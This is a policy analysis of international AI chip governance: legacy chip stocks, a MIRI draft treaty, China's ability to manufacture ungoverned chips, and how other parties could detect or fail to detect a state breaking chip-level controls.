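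An H100 draws 700 watts, and a data centre needs roughly twice as much power as its chips. A site with 80,000 H100s would therefore need about 112 megawatts. A state in a hurry would probably clear out an existing data centre rather than build a new one.

The connections between chips may be the easiest part for other parties to control. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let the treaty authority restrict the fast links that training needs. The state might undo this restriction quickly. If 80,000 chips sat in 10,000 servers and a technician needed an hour to reconnect each server, 200 technicians would finish in 50 working hours. But if the parties had removed the high-speed switches and cables from the country, the state would first have to buy or make thousands of them, which could take much longer than the rewiring.

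### What wears the stock down

Meta's Llama 3 training run gives a rough idea of how often chips fail under heavy use. It was interrupted at a rate of about once a year for every five chips. Permanent losses must have been well below 20% a year, because some of the faults were outside the chips and a restart or repair fixes many of the others. But these chips were fairly new, and failures may become more common with age.

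Epoch AI says that AI hardware generally lasts several years, though people disagree about exactly how long, and that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service. A100 sales fell away in 2023 as the H100 replaced it, according to Epoch, but Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* still lists 41,208 A100s in the clusters it tracks.

Companies often retire chips that still work because newer ones would make better use of the same power and space. Epoch estimates that Nvidia's GB300 can handle eight times as many requests from AI agents as the H200, the last major chip of the previous generation, so companies that sell access to models have a strong reason to replace their H200s. A state in breakout cares much less about electricity bills, and retirement could even help it, since large numbers of working chips would become cheap and leave known data centres.

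A shortage of spare parts would be a bigger problem, but technicians can take parts from broken machines. If 10% of chips failed at random in servers that hold eight each, only 43% of the servers would still have all eight working (0.9⁸). Technicians could raise that to 90% by moving working chips from some damaged servers into others. Reusing parts works less well for those that tend to wear out at the same age, such as fans and power supplies.

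### Share and amount

Suppose an agreement begins with 100 units of computing power, all of it on legacy chips, and 10% of the legacy computing power that remains is lost each year. After three years, 100 × 0.9³ ≈ 73 legacy units are left. If all new chips are governed and total computing power doubles every year, the total has grown to 800 units, so the legacy share is about 9%. That share halves roughly every ten months, while the amount of legacy computing power takes six and a half years to halve.

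The computing power needed for a forbidden training run does not depend on how much the world has in total. Seventy-three ungoverned units can do almost three quarters of the work of 100, even if the world also has 727 governed units.

The share also depends on what happens to production:

| Years | Legacy units | Share if the total doubles yearly | Share if new chips only replace losses | Share if production stops |
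|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 90 | 45% | 90% | 100% |
| 2 | 81 | 20% | 81% | 100% |
| 3 | 73 | 9% | 73% | 100% |
| 5 | 59 | 2% | 59% | 100% |

If production stops at the start, no governed chips are ever made, and the agreement depends entirely on how the parties handle the old ones. If production stops after a year of making governed chips, the legacy share stays at about 45%, provided both kinds fail at the same rate. A halt might also slow the loss of chips, because owners who can't buy replacements would take better care of what they have. Scher and colleagues would let production continue under monitoring, possibly with a cap that allows for replacements and modest growth. Under such a cap, the legacy share would fall much more slowly than if the total kept doubling.

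A constant loss of 10% a year is a simplification. At the other extreme, every chip would last exactly six years. Sales have been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so most of the stock would be recent when an agreement began. About 94% of it would still work after three years, 60% after five, and none after six. The actual decline would probably fall between these two cases. In both, most of the legacy stock would still be usable three years into an agreement.

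### Whether governing new chips is enough

Scher and colleagues reject the option of governing only new chips and waiting for the old ones to fall out of use, arguing that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. That option would be much simpler, because governments could work with a few chip makers and would not have to search every data centre for existing stock.

The simpler policy makes most sense if the aim is to keep a rival behind an advancing frontier, as with export controls. Suppose a dangerous run takes 80,000 H100-equivalents today and twice as many each year. A state with 3.6 million legacy H100-equivalents, losing 10% of what remains each year, would fall below the requirement after almost five years. In a pause, the limit would stay at 80,000, and at the same rate of loss the state would need about 36 years to fall below it.

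The old chips don't have to be as good as new ones. According to earlier research cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), people who can't get the best chips have an incentive to use larger numbers of weaker ones. This uses more electricity and makes the work harder to divide up, but a state can usually handle both.

Scher and colleagues therefore seem right about a treaty that sets a fixed limit on training. Rules for new chips would still be worth having, because the stock of ungoverned chips would otherwise keep growing, but the rules would do little about a breakout in the first few years.

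### Retrofitting

Scher and colleagues think that adding a governance mechanism to chips already in use could take one to two years if the parties are already tracking the chips, compared with the four years that CNAS allows for new chips to become widespread. Scher and colleagues also expect the mechanisms to need another two to five years of development, for a total of three to seven years.

To retrofit 3.6 million H100-equivalents in two years, China would have to retrofit about 4,900 a day, and the United States would have to do roughly ten times as many. The number of physical chips would be smaller, because many newer chips count as more than one H100. A firmware update could reach all the chips quickly, but a state could probably defeat it quickly too. Enclosures might take longer to defeat, but someone would have to install each one.

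Owners would also have to cooperate. Scher and colleagues point out that an owner can decline to update a chip's firmware. They suggest bundling location tracking with security updates, but expect this to work mainly on individuals, not states. A state that was hiding chips would not bring them in for retrofitting, so the parties would have to find the chips first.

### The MIRI plan for existing chips

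Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. Their November 2025 draft agreement is unusually specific about existing chips. It would give each state 120 days to find all clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025), list them and move them to declared facilities that inspectors can visit.

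The state would also have to submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and connections, with serial numbers where possible. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken or retired chip would count as working until the treaty authority had certified its destruction, which would stop the state from claiming to have scrapped chips while keeping them.

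Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership, with inspectors and monitoring equipment added. Smaller clusters would have to move, but their owners could keep using the chips remotely. If the authority could not reliably check what certain chips were doing, their owner would have to switch them off.

The search would start with the largest clusters:

| Deadline for monitoring | Clusters larger than | Time a cluster of that size needs to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
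|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 1.2 days |
| Day 10 | 1,000 | 12 days |
| Day 100 | 100 | 117 days |
| Year 2 | 16 | 2 years |

The deadlines closely match the time each size of cluster would need to exceed the limit. These times assume efficient 8-bit training, at more than twice the speed used for the earlier estimate that 1,000 H100s would need about a month.

The schedule for small clusters is less consistent. The draft gives states 120 days to consolidate every cluster above the threshold, but its timetable allows two years to find those with between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues expect that intelligence agencies could find sites with about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. They also admit that a staged search gives states more opportunity to hide chips.

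Even a cluster small enough to escape the rules could do some forbidden work. The draft limits further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the limit for new ones. At the speed the table assumes, 16 H100s would reach that limit in about 73 days.

### Many small clusters

A state could also spread its chips over thousands of sites, each below the threshold, and train one model across all of them over the internet. The 2025 draft forbids this, but inspectors who found one site might not be able to tell that it was part of a network. In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* proposed a second threshold to make such a network harder to build. Under it, the rules would also cover any cluster whose chips had more than 1,280 gigabytes of combined memory, the total for 16 H100s.

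The change matters especially for older chips. An A100 has a little under a third of an H100's computing power but can have the same 80 gigabytes of memory. The original rule would have allowed about 50 A100s at one unregistered site, and the new one allows 16.

MIRI simulated distributed training and estimates that the memory limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model this way and requires five times as many sites, bringing the total to tens of thousands. Technicians would visit all of these sites, and any technician might report the project. MIRI concludes that it would be very unlikely to stay secret. That seems plausible for a frontier model, though the result extrapolates from smaller published experiments. A run just above 10²⁴ FLOP would need far fewer sites and be easier to hide.

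### Registered chips can still be used

Registration and consolidation mainly make it harder to cheat in secret. Once a state expels the inspectors, its registered legacy chips work as well as before, so R could be a few days. Consolidation might help the state, because it puts the chips together in places with enough power.

Scher and colleagues see an advantage in this for the other parties, who would know where the chips are and could disable them if necessary. They acknowledge the concern that letting AI chips exist at all makes breakout time too short, and write that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if states dismantled the chips and the factories that make them. They decided against dismantling them so that existing AI services could keep running, and are optimistic that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough. They may be right, but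 the plan then relies on other governments acting within the time that a training run takes, with almost no extra delay from the hardware.

### When the route closes

Legacy chips stop being a way around the mechanisms when no state has enough usable ones to finish a forbidden run before the others can respond. Suppose the parties want a year of warning. The run in the worked timeline takes 80,000 H100s three months, so 20,000 could do it in a year. Each state would therefore have to be left with fewer than 20,000 usable legacy H100-equivalents. To keep a state from finishing a run of 10²⁴ FLOP within a year, the number would have to be below about 80.

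A state could get below the limit by retrofitting its chips, destroying them or moving them to a country it doesn't control. Chips that are only registered would still count toward the limit, because the state could seize them. Of 3.6 million chips, the parties could miss at most one in 180 under the higher limit and one in 45,000 under the lower one. Smuggled chips alone could exceed even the higher limit. Epoch's median estimate for China is 660,000 smuggled chips, 33 times that limit.

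If the parties waited, a stock of 3.6 million chips would take about 49 years to fall below 20,000 at a loss of 10% a year, or 23 years at 20%. If chips last only six years, the route would close six years after the last ungoverned chip was made, as long as nobody was secretly making more. Better algorithms would keep it open for longer. Scher and colleagues say the computation needed for a given capability has fallen threefold each year, and if that continues, the limit of 20,000 chips would have to drop to about 740 after three years.

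## Making new chips without the mechanisms

Even after the last legacy chip had gone, a state with access to a chip factory could make new chips that lack the mechanisms. Such chips need no bypass, so rollout time becomes the time the state takes to produce and install enough of them:

R = L + n/q

Here L is the delay before the first unrestricted chips are ready to use, n is the number the run needs, and q is the number the factory finishes each month. L is short if the factory already makes such chips, but it may be many years if the state has to build the factory first.

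### Who has to cooperate

A state needs the least outside help if its own companies design the chip and make it on its own territory. The designers, the factory and perhaps the memory maker are then all under its jurisdiction, although the factory may still depend on foreign equipment and spare parts. Ansari rates monitoring factory construction as deployable now, and reports that satellite images and electricity data can show whether an existing factory has shut down. But they would not show which chip design a running factory was making, so inspectors would have to go inside or examine the chips.

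A state could also divert chips from a factory that normally makes governed ones. This works best if the factory adds the mechanism after the silicon is finished, as with an enclosure, firmware or a guarantee processor that isn't paired with the chip. If the licence check is part of the silicon, a diverted chip still has it, and the state gains only a chip that isn't on the register.

The factory's managers may not know they are helping. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei bought roughly $500 million worth of wafers this way in 2024.

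Inspectors could compare the wafers that enter a factory with the chips that leave it, but defective chips complicate the count. Suppose half of a factory's chips work, giving it 500,000 H100-equivalents a year, but it reports that only 45% work. It could hide a tenth of its working chips, and in 19 months it would have the 80,000 H100-equivalents that the worked timeline requires. To prevent this, inspectors could count and destroy the rejects themselves.

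Finally, the factory could make a governed design with the mechanism left out or disabled. It would need the design files and usually a new set of masks, the plates that carry the pattern for each layer of the chip. If chips receive their licensing keys only after manufacture, the factory could install a key that the state controls and might not have to change the silicon. Inspectors could compare the masks with the approved design and test finished chips, but only if they were present at the right stage. The United States would also need cooperation from abroad to remove a mechanism from Nvidia's chips at TSMC's factories in Taiwan.

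### How long production takes

The best public figure for the manufacturing stages comes from JP Morgan, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend, Huawei's AI chip. TSMC takes about three months for similar chips.

A separate factory can make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor, at the same time. The table combines these figures with assumptions for the other stages.

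| Stage | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Major design change | 2–3 years | Typical figure given by CSIS |
| Removing a mechanism from a finished design | 3–6 months | Assumption |
| Making masks | 1–2 months | Assumption |
| Wafer processing and packaging at SMIC | About 8 months | JP Morgan |
| Wafer processing and packaging at TSMC | About 3 months | JP Morgan |
| HBM, from wafer to finished AI chip | 5 months | Modelling assumption by Epoch AI |
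| Testing | Half a month | Assumption |
| Server assembly and installation | 1 month | Assumption |
| Building an advanced factory with foreign equipment | 3–5 years | Assumption |

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, or about 73,000 a month. At that rate, 80,000 take 1.1 months to make once chips are coming off the line, which gives these totals:

| Starting point | Time until 80,000 H100-equivalents are installed |
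|---|---|
| A running factory that makes unrestricted chips, or adds the mechanism after packaging | 2.6 months |
| A running factory that makes chips with the mechanism in the silicon | 15–19 months |
| No factory, but access to foreign equipment | 4–6 years |

The last row assumes that the state designs its chip during construction and that the new factory reaches Huawei's output immediately, which is generous.

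The large difference between the first two rows comes partly from unfinished chips. A factory that finishes 73,000 H100-equivalents a month and takes eight months to make each one has about 590,000 in production at any time. If the factory adds the mechanism at the end of production, a state that expels the inspectors can finish all of these chips without it. If the mechanism is built into the silicon, all of them will have it, and the state has to start again with blank wafers.

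Other parties might not see all of the 15 to 19 months, because the state could redesign the chip and perhaps make the masks in secret. If inspectors notice the change when the first altered wafers enter the factory, they have 10.6 months before the chips are installed, but only 2.6 months if they don't notice until finished chips come out.

### What China can make

China is the main test of this route because it has a working factory, its own chip designers and a strong incentive to avoid foreign suppliers. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. The Wall Street Journal's sources also expect 1.5 million, according to World Journal's *華為逆襲 今年AI晶片出貨將倍增*. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted at its September conference that supply could not keep up with demand.

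Estimates of performance vary more. Epoch AI finds that the Ascend 950, Huawei's main chip for 2026, does about half as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100. Tom's Hardware places one version, the 950PR, between the H100 and the faster H200. Number formats may explain part of the disagreement, because the 950PR running less precise 4-bit numbers roughly matches the H100's 8-bit speed. Huawei's chips are about a quarter as powerful as Nvidia's best according to the Wall Street Journal, and about a seventh as powerful according to Epoch AI.

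Epoch AI puts Huawei three to four years behind. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors the gap was only two years and that the real problem was production capacity. His company's experience suggests there is also a software problem. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, it couldn't complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei's software may have improved since, but a state planning a three-month run on Ascends should probably allow for delays.

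The Indian Express' *China’s Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* reports that Huawei plans to launch the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third. City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* says the series is three quarters ahead of schedule and will double performance. Huawei has also shipped more than 1,000 systems that link many chips together, so it already knows how to assemble them at scale.

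### Memory is the bottleneck

Estimates of SMIC's capacity depend on which chips count as advanced. The Wall Street Journal reports that Chinese manufacturers made about 30,000 advanced wafers a month in 2025 and plan to exceed 500,000 by 2030. Tom's Hardware describes a plan to expand SMIC's most advanced production fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting point of about 20,000. It also gives a 2025 figure of 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month for a wider category that includes older processes.

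Even the lowest figure, 20,000 wafers a month, is enough for a breakout. A run that needs 80,000 H100-equivalents would take about 160,000 Ascend 950s, each with two processor dies of roughly 400 square millimetres. A standard wafer holds about 140 such dies, but some would be defective. Epoch AI illustrates the effect of defects by supposing that 70% of the dies for a 137-square-millimetre phone chip work. At the same density of defects, about 35% of the larger dies would work (0.7^(400/137)), or about 50 per wafer. The state would therefore need about 6,400 wafers, which is less than ten days' production.

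HBM is much scarcer. Epoch AI breaks down its estimate for 2026 by the source of each chip's memory. The right-hand column follows from Epoch's performance figures.

| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled or smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

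Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before American export controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. Without foreign HBM, Huawei could make about 500,000 H100-equivalents a year. But three quarters of that would be 950PRs, which Huawei designed for running models, with less than half the memory bandwidth of the 950DT. Its output of training chips with Chinese HBM would be only 120,000 H100-equivalents a year.

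That should change soon. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to raise HBM production from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. On that basis, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 with Chinese HBM alone. This would be only about 1% of Nvidia's output, but enough to supply the 80,000 in the example every month.

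### Extreme-ultraviolet lithography

Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on wafers. The finest patterns need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these, and China cannot buy them. SMIC uses older deep-ultraviolet machines and exposes each layer several times, which costs more and ruins more chips. Epoch AI expects this to keep SMIC at roughly its current level, equivalent to 5–7 nanometres, until the end of the decade.

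China is trying to build its own EUV machine. *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* (Jacobs) cites a Reuters report that scientists in Shenzhen completed a prototype in early 2025, using some components from older ASML machines. The prototype produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips is 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

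Outside experts are more sceptical. Ahn Jin-ho, a materials scientist at Hanyang University, thinks China is unlikely to have a machine for high-volume production within the next decade, according to The Korea Herald's *Why China’s EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade*. Analysts cited by the Wall Street Journal say China needs at least ten years to match today's machines, and the most pessimistic say 50. These forecasts don't necessarily rule out a working chip in 2030, because a laboratory could make a few chips long before a factory could make millions.

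Recent progress on components fits the slower forecasts. In autumn 2026 the Chinese startup Langdao Silex displayed an EUV light source with a claimed output of 15 watts, which it expects to commercialise in another three to five years. ASML's machines once used sources of 125 to 150 watts, and even those were far too weak for mass production, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. Langdao also probably measured its output at a more favourable point, which would make the real gap larger.

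EUV matters a great deal for whether China can catch up with Nvidia, but much less for a breakout from a treaty with a fixed limit, because SMIC can already make enough processors without it. A state with neither a chip factory nor access to foreign equipment would have to repeat much of what China has been doing for years, and would probably need more than a decade.

### When production beats a bypass

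In the worked timeline, a state that had finished its development in secret would need 3.5 months with a class break or 8.5 months with a per-chip bypass, both including three months of training. With a factory already making unrestricted chips, it would need 5.6 months. At China's estimated 2026 rate, the factory would supply about 2,400 H100-equivalents a day, five times as many as the example's 200 workstations could unlock. A state would therefore prefer a class break if it had one, but otherwise making new chips could easily be faster than unlocking old ones.

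Even if nobody could ever bypass a licence check in the silicon, a state with a factory like SMIC's could replace its governed chips with new ones that lack the check. If inspectors noticed the first altered wafers, the state would finish the three-month run 13.6 months later. By the fastest-route rule, an unbreakable mechanism would therefore add less than 11 months to overt breakout time.

The importance of production depends heavily on the size of the forbidden run. The table shows manufacturing time, excluding the initial delay, at three of the annual rates above.

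| H100-equivalents needed | All memory sources (880,000 a year) | No foreign HBM (500,000) | Chinese HBM only (120,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 hours | 18 hours | 3 days |
| 80,000 | 1.1 months | 1.9 months | 8 months |
| 1 million | 14 months | 2 years | 8 years |

A thousand H100s could cross the draft treaty's training limit in a month, so any ongoing production of unrestricted chips would make the mechanisms irrelevant to that limit. If the dangerous capability needs a million H100s, production on China's present scale would be slow, and the greater worry would probably be a state bypassing the mechanisms on chips it already has. Bypassing would probably also be the greater worry if the state had to build a factory first, because construction takes years and is visible to satellites.

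### Whether the window is closing

Ansari argues that hardware governance is possible only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, since governments can require a mechanism only from manufacturers they can influence. TSMC, Samsung and Intel dominated advanced manufacturing in 2023. Developing and widely deploying the mechanisms would take five and a half to eight years, and Ansari thinks this concentration of manufacturing may not last much longer than that. Ansari's sources disagree about how soon China could end it. One expects Chinese independence to be "years if not decades away", while another describes Chinese chips as approaching parity with recent Western designs.

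If the aim is to keep China behind the frontier, the mechanisms are likely to remain useful beyond 2030. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for that year, China devotes 18 times as many wafers to HBM, and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, at most 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

For a fixed limit on training, it is already too late to act without China. Even if Washington required a licence check on every Nvidia chip, Huawei would still make 80,000 H100-equivalents every five weeks. If serious work on the mechanisms began at the end of 2026, they would come into wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei would be making 80,000 H100-equivalents about every two days well before then.

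An agreement that includes China depends less on chip production being concentrated. It needs inspectors in every advanced factory, and fewer than two dozen factories were making chips below 14 nanometres in 2023. Huawei is adding two dedicated plants, but a few more factories would make inspection more expensive, not impossible. Equipment supply is also more concentrated than chip supply. ASML makes only about 70 EUV machines a year, and the proposed Match Act would press American allies to restrict both sales and maintenance of chipmaking equipment bound for China, according to The Standard.

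Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) also doubts that control over chips will last, because algorithms are improving. It cites DeepSeek, which released a competitive model despite the export controls. DeepSeek still needed thousands of Nvidia chips, so its success doesn't show that chips have stopped mattering. But as better algorithms reduce n, a small factory can make enough chips sooner.

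### The backdoor dispute

Requiring the mechanisms could speed up the loss of concentration in the chip industry, because buyers may not want chips that a foreign government can track or switch off. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. According to CSIS, the regulator cited claims by American experts that the chips could reveal their location or be disabled remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any backdoor.

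The regulator's questions do not show that a backdoor existed, and China had other reasons to discourage purchases. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said that selling China Nvidia's "fourth best" product would keep it dependent on American technology. Senior Chinese officials reportedly found this insulting. The Wall Street Journal's sources say the authorities privately told companies to stop buying Nvidia chips while publicly raising security concerns. A vice-premier reportedly called those who refused domestic chips traitors.

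But a governed chip would give the regulator a much stronger case. If only the American government could issue operating licences, a Chinese buyer would be right to see the licences as a foreign off-switch. Ansari also cites a game-theoretic model of export controls in which very strict rules backfire by speeding up the rival's innovation.

In China, most of this effect may have happened already. Bernstein analysts put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at 66% in 2024, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since said that the share has fallen to zero. In *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, Deng (2026) expects the two Chinese companies to dominate. The United States licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 on the condition that buyers use the chips inside China, but Beijing had told companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad. Nvidia had not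 shipped any H200s by the time of Tom's Hardware's report. A new tracking or licensing rule can hardly push Chinese buyers much further away from Nvidia.

Other countries still have to decide whether to buy chips with the mechanisms. CSIS compares these chips to the F-35 fighter, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying, partly because of American control over its software. CSIS expects some customers to look for chips from suppliers they consider neutral. For now they have few alternatives, since Huawei can't meet demand even in China. Liang expects the shortage to ease considerably in about five years, roughly when the first strongly governed chips might become widespread. American suppliers would then be asking customers to accept the mechanisms just as unrestricted alternatives became easier to buy.

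A treaty that covered Huawei as well as Nvidia would remove much of this incentive, because Chinese buyers could no longer avoid the mechanisms by choosing a domestic chip. It would also require China to let foreign inspectors into SMIC's factories, and require the United States to accept licences that it could not issue or withhold alone.

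## When breaking the mechanism gives warning

A mechanism gives other parties time to respond only if they know that a state has broken it. Some breaks are hard to hide, because the state has to stop applying for licences, cut open enclosures or send the inspectors home. Others leave no trace outside the data centre, and the state keeps sending the same reports.

### What each sign proves

| Sign | What it shows | Possible innocent explanations |
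|---|---|---|
| The owner doesn't renew licences | The chips should stop when their current licences expire | Retired chips, a lost connection, a fault at the licensing authority |
| Attestation reports stop | Outsiders can no longer check what the chips are running | Power cut, network outage |
| An enclosure breaks or raises an alarm | Somebody may have reached the chip | Repair, accident, faulty sensor |
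| Chips are missing from the inventory | They may be in a laboratory or a hidden data centre | Clerical error, loss in transit |
| The state refuses entry to inspectors | It has something to hide, or is leaving the agreement | A dispute over military or commercial secrets |
| Chips run after their licences expire | Somebody has bypassed the licence check | An error in the authority's records |

Only the last of these comes close to proving a bypass. An expired licence may just mean that the mechanism is working, since a governed chip should stop when its licence runs out. To detect a bypass, the other parties also have to see that the chips are still running.

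For a large site, electricity use is probably the best evidence. A data centre with 80,000 H100s draws about 112 megawatts, and most of that should disappear when the chips stop. Ansari notes that infrared imaging can also reveal data centres from a distance by their heat. Neither method can distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, so a state could claim that other machines were using the power. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, states should avoid housing AI chips with unrelated computers, which would make this claim harder to believe. A group of 1,000 chips needs only about 1.4 megawatts, which a state could hide in the electricity use of a factory.

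### Breaks that nobody sees

A covert break may produce none of these signs. A state that has stolen attestation keys can use ordinary computers to sign reports of permitted work while the real chips train a forbidden model. It can also keep applying for licences it no longer needs, so that the authority's records look normal.

The formula for overt breakout time assumes that other parties can see the whole rollout and training run. If false reports hide those stages too, the warning shrinks to whatever time is left when somebody finds out, which may be zero. The table compares three arrangements for the 91-day run in the worked timeline, assuming that a visiting inspector would recognise a forbidden run.

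| Arrangement | Warning before the run ends |
|---|---|
| No mechanism, inspections every 30 days | At least 61 days |
| A mechanism that takes 5 days to break, always visibly | 96 days |
| A mechanism that takes 4 years to break, secretly, with no inspections | Possibly none |

The strongest mechanism gives the least warning here. It still helps, because it took four years to break and no breakout on those chips was possible before then. The warning is short because the parties trusted the hardware and ended inspections. If they had kept inspecting, they would still have had at least 61 days.

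That temptation is likely to be strong, because avoiding intrusive inspections is one of the main attractions of governed chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a mature system of chip-enforced rules might let most AI computing go largely untracked and uninspected. They would still want some inspections, because they doubt anyone could entirely trust the tamper protection. *Verification for International AI Governance* likewise treats every verification tool as imperfect and recommends combining tools with different weaknesses.

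A state that secretly bypasses the mechanism on its own chips could also use it to disable other states' chips. Aarne and Petrie consider a system in which chips lock unless all the major powers regularly sign new rules. A state that had freed its own chips could refuse to sign, and everyone else's chips would stop when the current rules expired. The other states might first learn of the breakout when the chips in their own data centres shut down. To prevent this, a majority could be allowed to extend the existing rules.

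### What a few days can buy

A mechanism that delays an attacker by only a few days can still be useful if nobody can break it without being detected. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state that receives a complaint has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. If the agreement's executive council then calls for a challenge inspection, the state must admit inspectors within 24 hours. Getting from complaint to inspection therefore takes about six days if the council decides immediately. The state gains nothing by stalling if the chips stay locked for that long.

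Clear evidence of a violation can give governments far more time than the delay caused by having to break the mechanism. Suppose governments need 60 days to make a response effective once they are sure of a violation, and 40 days to agree on what ambiguous evidence means. If the break is visible and delays the attacker by five days, the response takes effect 36 days before the run ends (96 − 60). If the evidence is ambiguous and the mechanism causes no delay, the response takes effect nine days after the run ends (91 − 100). Clearer evidence accounts for 40 of the 45 days' difference, and the mechanism's resistance accounts for the other five.

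Quick detection should also make cheating less attractive. Aarne and Petrie expect it to keep the first defector's chance of winning an AI race near 50%, well below the 74% at which defecting would be worthwhile in their example, because the other side can abandon its own restrictions immediately. This works best when the agreement only verifies what chips do. If the chips enforce the rules, the other side must first unlock its own chips, and could need longer to do so than the defector, which has already done the work.

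None of this helps much against a very short run. A site with 80,000 H100s needs only about nine hours to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, so no government could respond to even an unmistakable alarm in time.

### False alarms

Suppose the parties install 100,000 enclosures, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of raising a false alarm. The expected number is

100,000 × 0.001 = 100 false alarms a year

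or about two a week. An inspectorate could probably handle this. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field that year, so 100 extra visits would add about 3% to a workload of that size. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, there would be 1,000 visits, an increase of about a third.

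Examining every enclosure in person would take much more work. About 275 IAEA inspectors regularly visit sites, and in 2021 the agency verified about 27,900 seals. Examining 100,000 enclosures once a year would mean more than three and a half times as many checks.

Suppose 10,000 licences lapse in a single week, more than 5,000 times the usual weekly number of enclosure alarms. If enclosures fail independently, even ten false alarms in one week should happen only about once in 580 years, so random faults could not explain 10,000 lapses.

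A single shared fault could still explain the lapses, since a damaged cable or a software error at the licensing authority might affect thousands of chips at once. But an error at the authority would probably affect owners in several countries, and chips that had lost their licences would draw little power. If all 10,000 lapses are in one state and its data centres are still running at full load, an innocent explanation is very hard to believe.

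Small breaks are easier to hide among false alarms. If there were normally 100 false alarms a year, the total would typically vary by about 10 in either direction, so a state that opened one enclosure a month would raise it to 112, which would look unremarkable. If each enclosure is a rack of 72 chips, the state would reach 864 chips in a year. That is plenty for a laboratory and almost enough to cross the draft treaty's limit in a month. Reaching 80,000 chips at that pace would take 93 years. Investigating each alarm would make even small breaks riskier, but only if inspectors could tell a faulty sensor from a careful intrusion.

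Monitoring based on what the chips appear to be doing could raise many more false alarms. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, using measurements such as power consumption and network traffic. If that meant wrongly flagging 5% of innocent clusters, a weekly check of 1,000 innocent clusters would produce 50 false alarms each time. The accuracy figure comes from settings where nobody was trying to disguise the work. Ansari found no published study of the false-alarm rate for detection based on power use alone.

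### Excuses

A state can make a large break look ordinary by spreading it out. If it let 200 licences lapse each week and said it was retiring old chips, 10,000 chips would leave the system in 50 weeks without a large drop in any single week. The other parties should therefore keep a running total of lapsed licences. The draft agreement's rule that a broken chip counts as working until somebody certifies its destruction would help, because the state would need a destroyed chip to account for each lapsed licence.

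The state could also make some of its chips disappear and plausibly blame an accident or theft, which Aarne and Petrie call the "missing chips problem". They propose that the licensing authority show that it is refusing licences to the missing chips, which should then be useless wherever they are. That would reassure other parties if the loss were an accident, but not if the state might already have a way to bypass the mechanism.

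A state could also blame a site's silence on a network outage. Even a nine-hour outage could hide a short run of the kind described above. The chips could record their activity during the outage and report it afterwards, but a state with their keys could forge the record. An agreement could reduce arguments by fixing in advance how long a site may stay silent before its chips must be shut off and inspectors must confirm it.

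Lawful withdrawal is harder to deal with, since a state that has left an agreement can refuse inspectors without breaking any promise. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice, during which the state would have to move its large clusters and chipmaking equipment abroad or make them permanently unusable, under supervision. A state that gave notice but kept its chips running would be violating the agreement. The notice period is four times as long as the run in the worked timeline, so the state might still gain time by arguing about where the chips should go. The other parties could prevent this by refusing to renew the state's licences as soon as it gave notice, if they held enough of the signing keys.

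Under the draft, a challenge inspection needs the consensus of the executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Either could apparently veto an inspection of its own territory. A veto would look suspicious, but it would give the other parties much less evidence than an inspection would.

### Broken seals in nuclear safeguards

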